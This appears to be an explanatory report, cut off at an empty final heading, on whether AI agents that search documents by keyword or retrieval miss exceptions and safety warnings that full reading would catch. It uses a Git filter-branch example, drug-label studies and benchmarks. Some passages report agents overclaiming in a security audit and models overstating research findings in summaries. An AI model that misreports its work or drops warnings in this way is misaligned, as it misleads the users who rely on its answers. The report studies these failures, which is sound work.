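# Do AI agents miss caveats and safety warnings when they search documents instead of reading them?

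## What search-first reading is, and what counts as a missed caveat

AI agents are language models that use tools in a loop. They search files, open them, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. An agent that needs something from a long document often searches for a keyword, loads a few dozen lines around each match and answers from those instead of reading the whole document. This is search-first reading. In full reading, the agent loads the entire document, either at once or in parts. Writers often place an exception or a warning pages away from the passage it applies to, so an agent that reads only around its matches may answer without seeing it.

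Suppose a programmer has saved a file of passwords into a project under Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, and asks an agent for the command that removes the file from the project's whole history. The agent has the manual page for `git filter-branch` as a text file. It searches the page for "remove a file" and finds only one match, in the examples, just above the command `git filter-branch --tree-filter 'rm filename' HEAD`. The agent loads twenty lines from there and answers with the command.

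Git's documentation has a section headed WARNING roughly 200 lines above the match, or about three printed pages. It says that the command can mangle a history in ways that are hard to notice, that this can't be fixed without breaking compatibility, and that "its use is not recommended". It suggests `git filter-repo` instead. Two other caveats matter to this user in particular. The description section, also above the match, explains that Git keeps references to the original history, so the passwords are still in the repository. A safety section far below the match explains that the command rewrites only part of the history by default, which can leave the file on other branches.

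The twenty lines contain one caveat, that a plain `rm` fails on any commit that lacks the file, because it appears right below the command. An agent that reads this way sees only the caveats near the text it searched for. The run is invented, but the manual page is real and every step is ordinary. A model may also know from its training that `filter-branch` has a bad reputation and add the warning unprompted, but that won't help with a company's internal manual.

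### How an agent reads by searching

The usual search tool is grep, which prints every line of a file that matches a pattern. It scans the whole file, but only the matching lines reach the model. The agent picks a search term, runs grep, opens a window of text around a promising line number, and then searches again or answers. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a reading tool that returns 6,000 characters by default and at most 8,000. In one recorded run, an agent translating a sentence from Kalamang searched a grammar of about 19,000 lines for a word from the sentence and opened a 36-line passage. In another, on a question about breaches of consumer law, one read returned 28 lines of a 657-line report.

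*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent keeps calling tools until it is confident enough to answer, and grep matches patterns whether or not they are relevant to the question. Nothing in the basic loop checks the text outside the passages that the search returns.

The size of those windows depends partly on the harness, which Raschka defines in *Components of A Coding Agent* as the software scaffold around a model. A harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, supplies the tools, the instructions and a record of earlier steps. The document-search server in *Beyond Top-K* (2026) limits each read to 400 lines so that no single call returns too much text. A reading tool in *AT-AT* (2026), a paper on improving agents' tools automatically, returns up to 2,000 lines by default. The whole Git manual page is shorter than that, so one read from the top would have returned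 every warning on it. Even a 400-line read would have covered both the WARNING section and the example, so an agent doesn't have to search first in a document of this size.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is an older method in which a model answers from text that a search has fetched. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* describes the single-pass version. Software splits the documents into chunks, usually of no more than a few hundred tokens (word fragments, about four for every three English words). It converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the chunk's meaning, and stores it. When a question comes in, the software fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the prompt. Many systems also run BM25, a formula that ranks text by the exact words it shares with the query, because embedding search can miss a literal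 string such as an error code.

In single-pass RAG, the model receives one set of retrieved passages and cannot search again. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* that later reasoning cannot recover evidence the retriever filtered out early. An agent with grep has a better chance of finding such evidence because it can try another word or retrieve more of the text around a match. It can also use embedding search, and *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compared the two kinds of search in four harnesses. With either kind, the model works from the text its searches led it to, whereas in full reading it is given the whole text without searching.

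### Why agents search first

One reason to search documents instead of reading them in full is that it can cost less. Belcak and colleagues found that generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much, depending on the model, when the model runs with room for 256,000 tokens as when it runs with room for 16,000. They also priced a set of 1,600 questions about financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. At list prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $1,367.50 with the full documents in the prompt and between $498 and $534 with selective reading. But on a different set of long-document questions, GPT 5.6 Sol cost more with selective reading, at $90.20 against $79.20. Long inputs also slow models down. On a desktop machine, several open models took about twice as long per token at the longest inputs in their range.

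Limited space is a weaker reason to search a document instead of reading it than it used to be. A model's context window is the most text it can process in one call, and Belcak and colleagues list current windows from 200,000 to 1.05 million tokens. *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens. Large collections still exceed any window, but a single manual or drug label rarely does. In 2024, Anthropic was already telling developers that they could put anything under 200,000 tokens, about 500 pages, directly into the prompt.

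Filling the context window also reduces accuracy, though. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less reliably as the number of tokens in its context grows. The company therefore recommends using the smallest set of useful tokens that will do the job, and describes agents that load text only when they need it. It acknowledges that an agent without proper guidance can waste effort on dead ends or fail to identify key information.

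Developers also tell agents to search first. *Fast Context Understanding*, a lesson in the cloud company Vercel's course on building coding agents, adds this line to the agent's standing instructions: "Search before reading. Use grep first, then read only what you'll change." It also adds an instruction not to read files "just in case". The stated reason is that an agent that reads everything fills its context and uses up its budget before doing any work. In the lesson's example, searching first cuts the number of steps needed to add a rate limit to a login route from thirty to five. If the user names a file, the agent should open it directly.

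Vercel's lesson is about code, where the aim is to find the lines to change, and Vercel reports no tests of what the agent overlooks. But Vercel's *filesystem agents* extends the same advice to prose, using the example of long sales call transcripts, where the agent searches for the relevant sections and pulls only what it needs. Belcak and colleagues likewise instructed their agents to read only what they needed and not to dump the whole document.

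Discouraging agents from reading "just in case" is a problem for caveats, because reading that way is how people come across warnings they did not know to look for. Not every harness discourages it. For example, *AT-AT* includes a revised tool description with an instruction for the agent to prefer one large window over many small ones.

### Four kinds of caveat

A caveat is any statement that limits, conditions or warns about another statement or action. Caveats serve different purposes, and a single document can contain every kind. FDA's *Methotrexate tablets, for oral use*, a label on the US drug regulator's site, is an example. Doctors prescribe methotrexate for some cancers and, in low doses, for rheumatoid arthritis. The recommended starting dose for arthritis is 7.5 mg once a week.

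| Kind of caveat | What it does to the answer | Example from the methotrexate label |
|---|---|---|
| Exception to a rule | Makes the answer wrong for some cases | Pregnant women must not take the drug for arthritis (section 4) |
| Condition on an answer | Makes the answer depend on a further fact | Patients with reduced kidney function need close monitoring and may need a lower dose or none (section 8.6) |
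| Limitation of a finding | Weakens what the evidence can support | Trials had too few people aged 65 and over to tell whether they respond differently (section 8.5) |
| Safety warning | Tells the reader what harm can follow | Patients have died after taking weekly doses daily by mistake (section 5.9) |

These kinds of caveat can overlap. The label's statement that more than 20 mg a week raises the risk of serious side effects is both a condition and a warning. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because missing an exception can reverse an answer, while missing a limitation usually leaves the answer unchanged but too confident.

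A keyword search is also more likely to find some of them than others. The arthritis dose appears in section 2.3 and again in the summary at the front of the label. An agent that searches for "rheumatoid arthritis" and reads around the match in the summary will probably also load the warning about daily dosing, which is in a box a few dozen lines above. The advice on reduced kidney function is in neither place, so an agent that reads a reasonable number of lines around the dose will still miss it.

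The caveats an answer should contain depend on who is asking. For a 70-year-old man, the thin evidence on older patients is relevant but the pregnancy exception is not. Caveat retention is the share of relevant caveats that appear correctly in the answer or that the agent follows in its actions. For example, an agent that removes the password file with `git filter-repo` has followed Git's warning even if it never mentions it.

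### Retrieval loss and reporting loss

An agent surfaces text when it brings that text into the model's context through a search result or a read. A caveat missing from the answer is a retrieval loss if the agent never surfaced it, and a reporting loss if it did. The Git run was a retrieval loss. If the agent had read the whole page and still replied with only the command, the programmer would have been no better off, but it would have been a reporting loss.

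Telling the two kinds of loss apart requires a log of what the agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes a run in which Claude Fable 5 audited the security of a project of 100 files. The researchers had planted four defects in four files, and the agent flagged none of them. It never opened three of those files, so those three omissions are retrieval losses. It opened the fourth, but it read only 42% of the project's lines, so that omission could be either kind, depending on whether the agent read the faulty lines. These were defects in code, but the same method applies to missed caveats.

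To check whether an agent missed a caveat, we need a log of which passages the run surfaced. Li and colleagues count a document as surfaced once a snippet of it appears in the record, which suits their purpose of checking whether an agent reached the right documents. But by that count, the Git manual page is surfaced as soon as grep prints one line of it. If passages are counted instead, coverage, the share of a document or collection that a run surfaced, would be about twenty of the Git page's several hundred lines.

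A harness can also remove surfaced text from the model's context. In some settings, Li and colleagues' harness clears old search results once they pass 240,000 characters in total, and keeps only those from the last twelve turns. If the agent loaded a warning early and the harness cleared it before the answer, that counts as a reporting loss, even though the warning was no longer in the model's context.

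Reading more of the document reduces retrieval loss. It does nothing for reporting loss and may add to it, if context rot is as general as Anthropic describes. So the comparison can come out either way. Suppose a searching agent surfaces a share $s$ of the relevant caveats and passes on a share $a$ of those, while the same model with the full text passes on a share $b$. Leaving aside caveats that the model supplies from memory, retention is $s \times a$ with searching and $b$ with full reading. The search penalty is the difference:

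$$\text{search penalty} = b - s \times a$$

With made-up figures, an agent that finds 80% of the caveats by searching and reports 90% of those retains 72%. If the model reports 85% when given the full text, the penalty for searching is 13 percentage points. If the length of the text lowers that rate to 65%, the penalty is minus 7 points, and searching is safer.

The question is whether searching causes a model to miss more caveats than reading the same text in full. Comparing a product that searches with one that loads the whole file can't answer this, because the two usually also differ in model, instructions and tools, and agents tend to search when documents are long. Scores for correct answers are also insufficient. Belcak and colleagues found that selective reading matched or beat full input on almost every set of questions they tried, but their tests scored the answers, and the bare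 `filter-branch` command would pass as a correct answer to the programmer's question.

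## Why a search can pass over a caveat

An agent can miss a caveat when it picks its search terms, when the search returns matches, when it reads the text around those matches, or when it decides to stop. The results usually contain no sign that something is missing.

### How a caveat drops out

Agents usually take their search terms from the question, and a caveat may share none of its words. The programmer in the Git example asked about removing a file, but the warning near the top of the manual page is about mangled histories, so grep can't match it to the question. BM25 also leaves out any passage that shares no words with the query. *CeQe* (2026) points out that re-sorting the list of candidates afterwards can't bring the passage back.

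A difference in wording between a question and a document can make a search much less likely to find the right text. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) tested three retrieval systems on 25 questions about public benefits, each worded once in official terms and once in plain language. The systems returned the right text among their first five results 96 to 100% of the time with official terms, but only 36 to 44% of the time with plain language. One of the plain-language questions BM25 missed was whether a green-card holder has to wait. A required wait is a condition on eligibility, so it counts as a caveat in the sense used here.

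Embedding search compares meanings and should do better, but it can also miss documents. In *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), each question named a software flaw by its number in the public CVE catalogue, and the search had to find the release note for the patch. None of the 159 release notes contained the number, and embedding search failed on 87% of the questions.

In both studies, the user asked about what the search missed. But someone who asks for a dose or a command often doesn't know there is a warning to ask about, so rewording the question wouldn't help.

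A search can also miss a caveat that is far from the text it applies to. Writers state many caveats once, for a whole section or document, and don't repeat them at each place where they apply. One example is the line that gives the unit for the figures in a financial report. Statutes contain many others. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) describes how § 437 of the German Civil Code lists a buyer's remedies by pointing to other sections, such as § 439 and § 323, and how any section that mentions a "consumer" relies on the definition in § 13 without citing it. *CRAwLeR* (2026) uses such links to build test questions for legal search. The answer to each question is in a passage that a reader can recognise as the answer only by following a reference to another passage.

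Reading the text around a match helps if the window reaches far enough. *NativeScope* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 100 questions about research papers. Each question came with a known starting paragraph, and the target paragraphs were at least four paragraphs away, either in the same section or a little before or after. The software could return up to 1,024 tokens. Reading outward from the starting paragraph covered 45% of the target paragraphs, and embedding search over the whole paper covered 47%. Using the paper's structure to first narrow the search to the right section or direction covered 89%. That is a best case, because Wang supplied the correct starting point. The targets weren't caveats, but a caveat four paragraphs away would be just as hard to reach.

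In a RAG system, a chunk boundary can also separate a caveat from its rule when the two are side by side. Prior and colleagues give an example from § 112 of the Civil Code. One sentence lets a minor who has permission to run a business make any contract the business involves, and the next excludes transactions that need the family court's approval. One of the chunking methods they compared, which uses a language model to choose the boundaries, split these two sentences. A search that returned only the first chunk would give the rule without its exception.

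Prior and colleagues also ran 525 questions from laypeople through 21 versions of the search. Keeping sections or subsections whole worked best, with 46 to 47% of the relevant sections in the top ten results. Fixed-size chunks and model-chosen boundaries did worst. The software traced each matching chunk back to its full section before scoring, so the test shows that bad boundaries make sections harder to find, but not how many exceptions were lost. An agent with grep has no fixed chunks, but the window of text it opens can also cut off an exception.

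A search also returns a limited number of results. If a manual states a rule in its summary, its main text and two examples, but states the exception only once, the four statements of the rule can outrank the exception, which may then be left out. Even when the right document is in the results, the agent may not open it. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) gave agents 540 questions that each depended on a particular paper. With keyword search, the paper never appeared in the results in 12% of cases. In another 51%, it appeared, but the agent answered incorrectly without opening it.

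Agents stop when they have a plausible answer, and an answer without its caveat looks complete. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents rather than the handling of caveats. On its hard tasks, which have 88 pages of products, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on page 1 in all 50 of its failed runs and bought something that met the requirements but wasn't the best choice. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier test, SeekBench, in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

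The closest evidence on missed caveats comes from *DRNOISE* (2026), which asked GPT-5.4 to answer 100 questions by piecing together business records, then added one document that stated a wrong answer outright. The average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of runs that gathered a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. Unlike the added document, a rule stated without its exception is incomplete rather than false, but in both cases the agent sees a direct answer and has little reason to keep looking.

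### Where these failures fit among known RAG errors

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues sorted RAG errors into sixteen types, grouped by stage: chunking, retrieval, reranking (a second model re-sorts the results and passes on the best) and generation of the answer. They then built a RAG system of the kind companies use and gave it 3,108 questions in English on subjects such as finance, law and medicine, of which it got 832 wrong.

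| How the caveat drops out | Closest error type | Share of the 832 errors |
|---|---|---|
| It uses different words from the question | Low relevance (retrieval) | 33 |
| It applies from a distance | Missed retrieval (retrieval) | 229 |
| A chunk boundary cuts it off | Context mismatch (chunking) | 207 |
| Other passages take the available places | Missed retrieval, or low recall (reranking) | 229 and 53 |
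| The agent stops too early | None | – |

Some causes don't match a single error type. Different wording, for instance, can make a system return irrelevant text, miss relevant text, or both. The counts are also rough, because a language model assigned the error types and agreed with human annotators only 40% of the time. Still, the two types that best describe a lost caveat, missed retrieval and context mismatch, were the most common.

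One of the chunking errors shows how a search can miss a caveat. The question was why the Philippines gets so many typhoons. The search ranked the passage with the answer too low because the passage said that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, without naming the Philippines. A search can miss a warning about "this command" or "this medicine" for the same reason, once software separates the warning from the heading that names the command or medicine.

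The study has no error type for stopping a search too early, because the system searched only once per question. It also looked only at wrong answers. A correct answer that lacked a caveat would count as an error only if the reference answer contained the caveat, and it would then probably be classed as an "incomplete answer". Only 17 of the 832 errors are of that type, but this is little evidence about caveats, since the questions weren't written to test for them.

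### Safety facts in drug labels

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, measured where official US drug labels put their safety information. They used PrimeKG, a medical database that links drugs to diseases. For each of 472 drugs, they picked three diseases that the drug treats (indications) and three conditions that the database lists as reasons not to take it (contraindications), for a total of 1,416 facts of each kind. They then used software to check whether the drug's label named each disease or condition.

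A label counted as naming a disease if it contained the standard name or an alternative name. The alternative names came from Wikipedia pages that redirect to the disease's article, so "juvenile diabetes" counted as type 1 diabetes. The software ignored capitalization, matched whole words and skipped names shorter than four characters. Broader terms didn't count, so "liver disease" did not match cirrhosis. Where several manufacturers sold a drug, the researchers pooled up to five labels.

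| Text checked | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| The section headed for that kind of fact | 19.07% | 2.61% |
| The whole label | 23.73% | 22.88% |

The section on indications contained about four fifths of the indications that the software found anywhere in the label, but the section headed Contraindications contained only about a ninth of the contraindications. An agent that searched for that heading and read only that section would have missed the rest.

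Rayeed and colleagues checked whether their matching rule had produced this result. They paired each drug with unrelated diseases from the contraindication list to see how often a disease name turns up by chance. The disease appeared somewhere in the drug's label in 2.82% of these pairs. Four annotators also read the Contraindications section for 50 conditions that the software hadn't found there, to see whether the rule had missed reworded facts. A majority agreed on 49 of the conditions, of which 45 were absent, three were there in other words, and one appeared only as a broader group.

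PrimeKG uses "contraindication" broadly, so the low figure doesn't mean that the labels are badly organised. When the annotators read label sentences that named one of these conditions, they classed 83% as warnings or precautions and 11% as outright prohibitions. The Contraindications section is for prohibitions, and labels put most of the other safety facts in the boxed warning, the warnings and precautions, the adverse reactions or the section on specific groups of patients. Of the four caveats taken from the methotrexate label earlier, only the pregnancy exception is in its Contraindications section. "Contraindications" sounds like the most relevant heading, but a search that goes only there would find only a few of a label's caveats.

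Even the whole label included fewer than a quarter of the contraindications, partly because the database is more specific than the text. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, PrimeKG lists "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", but the boxed warning says "myasthenia gravis", and the software didn't count that as a match. The absolute percentages are therefore probably too low, but the same matching rule applied to both rows of the table.

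Searching for warning words instead of headings can also miss caveats. The researchers tried a filter that looked for treatment words when checking indications, and for words such as "contraindicated", "avoid", "caution" and "risk" when checking contraindications. It agreed with the annotators on only 64% of sentences. Many safety facts are bare list items, such as "Hematological: agranulocytosis, thrombocytopenia", and only the heading above the list identifies them as harms. A grep for "warning" or "avoid" would skip those lines.

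The study also tested whether models can use a safety fact once they have it. The researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions, and 406 of them asked in which disease a drug must not be given. The wrong options were closely related diseases where possible, and the models could also answer that they didn't have enough information. Each model answered every question from memory and then again with a passage of up to 1,800 characters. The researchers took the passages from Wikipedia and research abstracts and trimmed them to keep any mention of the right answer.

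When the passage named the disease, the average accuracy of the three larger models rose by 14.2 percentage points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications. When the passage mentioned neither the disease nor its broader family, accuracy fell by 8.9 and 11.3 points, because the models more often said they lacked information. On 135 contraindication questions where the drug's label named the condition, accuracy was 40.0% with the Wikipedia and research text, and a passage from the label raised it further to 55.8%. On the 211 questions where the label didn't name the condition, accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

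Rayeed and colleagues conclude that models use written safety facts as well as they use written benefits. This holds for how much the passage improved scores, but not for the final scores. When given a passage that named the disease, the three larger models answered 38% to 55% of the contraindication questions correctly, compared with 85% to 91% of the indication questions. They answered "not enough information" to 42% of the contraindication questions. So the models still often failed to report contraindications even when they had the relevant text.

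The passage tests used small models, though, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Current agents run on far more capable models, which would probably do better. But the questions asked for the contraindication directly, which is easier than mentioning it unprompted when asked about dosage.

Small models also can't fill in from memory what a search misses. In a separate test with five options per question, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered 22 to 27% of contraindication questions correctly without any text, compared with 20% for guessing. Their scores on indication questions rose with model size, from 32% to about 50%.

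### When searching loses more than full reading

The formula for the search penalty also works for a single caveat, with chances in place of shares: $s$ for surfacing it, $u$ (the earlier $a$) for reporting it once surfaced, and $v$ (the earlier $b$) for reporting it under full reading. Searching loses more if $s \times u$ is less than $v$, which means that

$$s < \frac{v}{u}$$

If, for illustration, $u = 0.85$ and $v = 0.70$, the break-even point is $0.70 / 0.85$, or about 0.82. An agent that surfaces 90% of caveats then retains 76.5% of all caveats, compared with 70% for full reading, while one that surfaces 60% retains only 51%. If $v$ is as high as $u$, searching can at best match full reading.

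There is some evidence that $s$ is the weak point in practice, at least in large collections. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, had agents search thousands of documents to find all those that met a condition. In one task, each document paired a claim with a passage, and the agent had to find every claim that its own passage contradicted. When an agent's searches had shown the model most of a matching document, the agent returned it 91% of the time. On three of the tasks, GPT models running in Codex had never been shown 84 to 98% of the documents they missed.

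Other studies suggest that $u$ varies a lot between models. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents small invented collections of documents in which the first search result supported a wrong answer and another document supported the right one. Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 runs where it opened the correcting document, but did so in 43% of the runs where it didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 opened the correcting document in 181 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them.

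*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) put the decisive passage into the context of two models. Among the answers the scoring software could read, 81% of Nemotron's and 96% of Qwen3.5's were correct. But Nemotron gave a readable answer in only 26 of 51 runs. In 19 runs, it kept searching until it hit the limit, even though it already had the passage.

*DRNOISE* reports figures that resemble both sides of the formula. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of 100 questions correctly when it had to search, and 91 when the prompt contained the false document and all the records for that question. This gap may overstate the penalty for searching instead of reading in full, because the prompt left out the rest of the collection. Reading a long document in full means taking in a lot of irrelevant text, and models leave things out even when the whole text is in the prompt.

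The three chances also aren't independent. An agent that opens more text raises $s$, but may lower $u$ by filling its context. When Leung and colleagues changed their chunking and passed more chunks to the model, missed retrievals fell from 229 to 122, while incomplete answers rose from 17 to 26. That rise is small and the classifier is unreliable, so it is only weak evidence that more text lowers $u$. Total errors fell from 832 to 534, so the extra text was worth including.

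### Reasons the argument can fail

Warnings often contain words that are easy to search for, such as the name of a drug, a chemical or a command. If the agent in the Git example had then searched for `filter-branch`, it would have matched the warning, along with many other lines. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), a study of farming advice, embedding search scored 0.970 on safety questions and only 0.093 on questions in farmers' everyday language. The safety questions used exact chemical codes and variety names found in the documents. Such words help users who ask about safety, but they help other users only if the agent searches for warnings without being told to.

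Differences in wording also matter less for agents that can use more than one kind of search. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) found that embedding search recovered much of what word matching missed on reworded questions, although word matching worked better for names and rare terms.

Many caveats are right next to the statement they limit. The exception in § 112 is in the next sentence, and § 122 of the same code sets out a liability in its first subsection and excludes some cases in its second. An agent that opens a few dozen lines around a match will usually load these caveats. A search is mainly at risk of missing caveats that are farther away, and the number of those depends on the document.

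Agents also search more than once, and some keep going after they have an answer. *KARL* (2026) describes a run in which the agent found the right answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches. *DRNOISE* includes a mathematical model that can be used to estimate how much this helps. Suppose an agent already has a plausible answer, stops with probability $q$ before each further search, and finds the missing caveat with probability $p$ in each search that it runs. With no limit on the number of searches, the chance that it finds the caveat before it stops is

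$$\frac{(1-q)\,p}{q + (1-q)\,p}$$

With $q = 0.2$, an agent that finds nothing runs four more searches on average. If each has a 50% chance of finding the caveat, the agent finds it 67% of the time. If each has a 5% chance, it finds it 17% of the time. If half of all caveats are in the first passage the agent reads, $s$ is 0.83 in the first case, just above the break-even point of 0.82, and 0.58 in the second, well below it. These numbers are made up too, but they show that extra searches help much more if the agent has some idea of what it is looking for.

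Later searches can also repeat the slant of the first. Xiao and Yu had users suggest a wrong answer at the start of some runs. The share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna surfaced evidence against that answer was 55.5 percentage points lower than when the user suggested nothing. The difference was small or zero for most of the other models, so this isn't true of agents in general.

The remaining objection is that a model may also miss many caveats when it reads the full text. If a long document lowers $v$ to 0.50 and $u$ stays at 0.85, the break-even point falls to 0.59. An agent that surfaces six in ten caveats would then retain slightly more caveats than the same model reading the whole document.

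## What models leave out when they have the whole text

Tests that put the whole text in the prompt measure $v$, the chance that a model reports a caveat when it has the full text. Any caveat missing from its answer is a reporting loss, because the caveat was in the prompt.

### Answers with open conditions

*ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) scores models on the conditions attached to an answer as well as the answer itself. Its 3,427 questions are about UK government policy pages. Each question comes with a short description of the asker's situation and the full text of one page. The pages average 1,358 tokens and never exceed 9,230. The model must give every answer that could apply and, for each one, list the conditions that the description doesn't settle. About a quarter of the questions have at least one such condition.

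In one item, Ann's husband has died, and she asks whether she can get a Funeral Expenses Payment. Under the rules on the page, applicants must be the partner, a close relative or a close friend of the person who died, which Ann is. They must also be arranging a funeral in the UK. The page also includes a warning that they might not get the payment if another close relative of that person is in work. Ann mentions neither point, so the correct output is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and "no" if another close relative is in work.

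The model picks its conditions from the page's elements, such as paragraphs and list items. Its list gets an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the listed conditions that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of the correct conditions that the model listed):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each correct answer is worth its F1 score instead of a full point, and the question's score is the average over the reference answers. If only answers counted, a bare "yes" to Ann would score 0.5, because it is one of two reference answers. Once conditions count, it scores 0, while a "yes" with the right condition scores 0.5. If the model also lists the rule about relationships, which Ann already meets, precision falls to one half, F1 to 0.67 and the score to 0.33. An unneeded condition therefore lowers the score even when no caveat is missing, so scores on this test don't measure caveat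 retention alone.

Systems from 2021 could hardly do the task. On the questions with conditional answers, the best one scored 45.2 out of 100 for its answers alone and 4.7 when conditions were also scored. It listed no conditions, and scored 4.7 only because some of these questions also have an answer without conditions. People scored 74.7 and 48.3 on a sample. They had little training, but their scores suggest that matching the reference list of conditions exactly is hard for people too.

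Lin, Lai and Feng (2024), in *Chain of Condition*, tried the task with language models. In their method, the model lists the conditions on the page and checks each one against the asker's description, and a short program then works out which conditions are still open. They ran GPT-3.5 with three different inputs:

| Text given to GPT-3.5 | Answers only | Answers and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Passages found by embedding search | 56.6 | 42.1 |
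| The whole page | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| Only the sections with evidence marked by annotators | 64.6 | 52.9 |

GPT-3.5 scored 4.4 points higher with the whole page than with search on answers alone, and 6.4 points higher once conditions counted. This is the kind of search penalty this report is about, though it is small and comes from a system that could search only once. Lin and colleagues put the search's recall at around 70% and noticed that it missed some necessary conditions. GPT-3.5 also scored 4.4 points lower with the whole page than with the marked sections, so irrelevant text seems to have lowered its score even on short pages. GPT-4 scored 56.9 with the marked sections, but the researchers didn't test it on whole pages.

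Most of the questions behind these scores have no unmet conditions. On those that do, GPT-3.5 scored 56.0 when only its answers were graded and 18.9 when its conditions were graded too, even though it was given only the relevant sections. With a plain prompt, it scored 40.7 and 12.9. The model was therefore far more likely to miss an unmet condition than the answer it applied to.

Some of the shortfall comes from errors in the benchmark. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine tests of this type and found faulty reference answers in several. One ConditionalQA question asks who, "other than" a colleague and her union representative, can go with a worker to a grievance meeting if the employer's policy allows it. The reference answer still includes the colleague and the representative, and it lists the employer's permission as an open condition even though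 the question assumes it, so a model that read the question properly would lose marks. The official scoring program, however, can raise scores by ignoring any question for which a model's prediction is missing. Xiao and Cai picked out individual cases and didn't estimate how common such errors are.

The scores on conditional questions are also imprecise. The test set isn't public, so researchers use the development set. *KGCaRe* (2026) counts only 63 conditional questions in it, so a score near 19 has a standard error of about 5 points.

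*MDCR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder by putting two to five scholarship or job notices into the prompt. The model had to work out whether an applicant could get at least one of them, whether the applicant could get all of them, or how many the applicant could get at most. It also had to list the conditions still open. Without an example to follow, GPT-4o gave the right short answer 76.4% of the time. Its F1 score for listing the conditions was 46.8 when a whole group had to match exactly and 60.8 with partial credit.

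The researchers then looked for errors in GPT-4o's and Llama 3 70B's answers to 100 questions. Missing conditions were the most common fault in the condition lists, at 62%. A list could have more than one fault, and 30% included conditions from notices for which the applicant wasn't eligible, while 27% repeated conditions the applicant already met. When the researchers told the models which sentences were conditions, which ones the applicant met and how they related to each other, missing conditions fell to 38%. So the models had trouble recognising conditions, but they also left out some they had been given.

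*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 ambiguous questions, such as who was king of England in 1688 (James II until December, then William III). The models listed the conditions that separate the different readings of each question. They all received the same 20 Wikipedia fragments per question instead of whole documents. The reference conditions came from those fragments, so a model that missed one left out something it had been given. A grading model scored each list against the reference from 0 to 1. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged between 0.305 and 0.317, while two larger models, GPT-4o and GLM4-Plus, scored around 0.45 to 0.50. GPT-4o had drafted the reference conditions, which may have helped it. The results are only loosely about caveats, because the conditions don't warn of anything.

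### Summaries that overstate research findings

Models also drop the limits on a finding when the whole text is a single paragraph. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it broadened the original's conclusions by turning a result about particular patients into a claim about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

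One original concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

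Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had no generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of those 80 abstracts newer models overgeneralised in their summaries.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

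Asking for accuracy made three of the four models tested with both requests more likely to generalise their conclusions. Across the whole study, it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why.

Experts had also summarised the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles, so summarising doesn't have to lose these limits. Compared with the experts' summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion.

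The counts probably overstate how many caveats are lost, because a change of tense is enough to count. "Coffee did not cause more irregular heartbeats" and "coffee does not cause more irregular heartbeats" differ in scope, but few readers would understand the evidence differently. On the other hand, the researchers coded only the claims about results, so a summary could leave out an article's whole limitations section without being counted.

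The newest models in the study date from early 2025. *Generics in science communication* (2026) used later ones, including DeepSeek-V3.1, but had them rate scientific claims rather than summarise papers. The models' ratings were consistently higher than laypeople's. This fits a tendency to take broad claims at face value, but it doesn't show whether newer models still overgeneralise at these rates.

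A faithful summary of an abstract can also overstate the paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covered one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. If this holds more widely, an agent that stops at the abstract loses information by not reading the rest of the paper, in addition to whatever it drops in summarising.

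### Weaker use of long inputs

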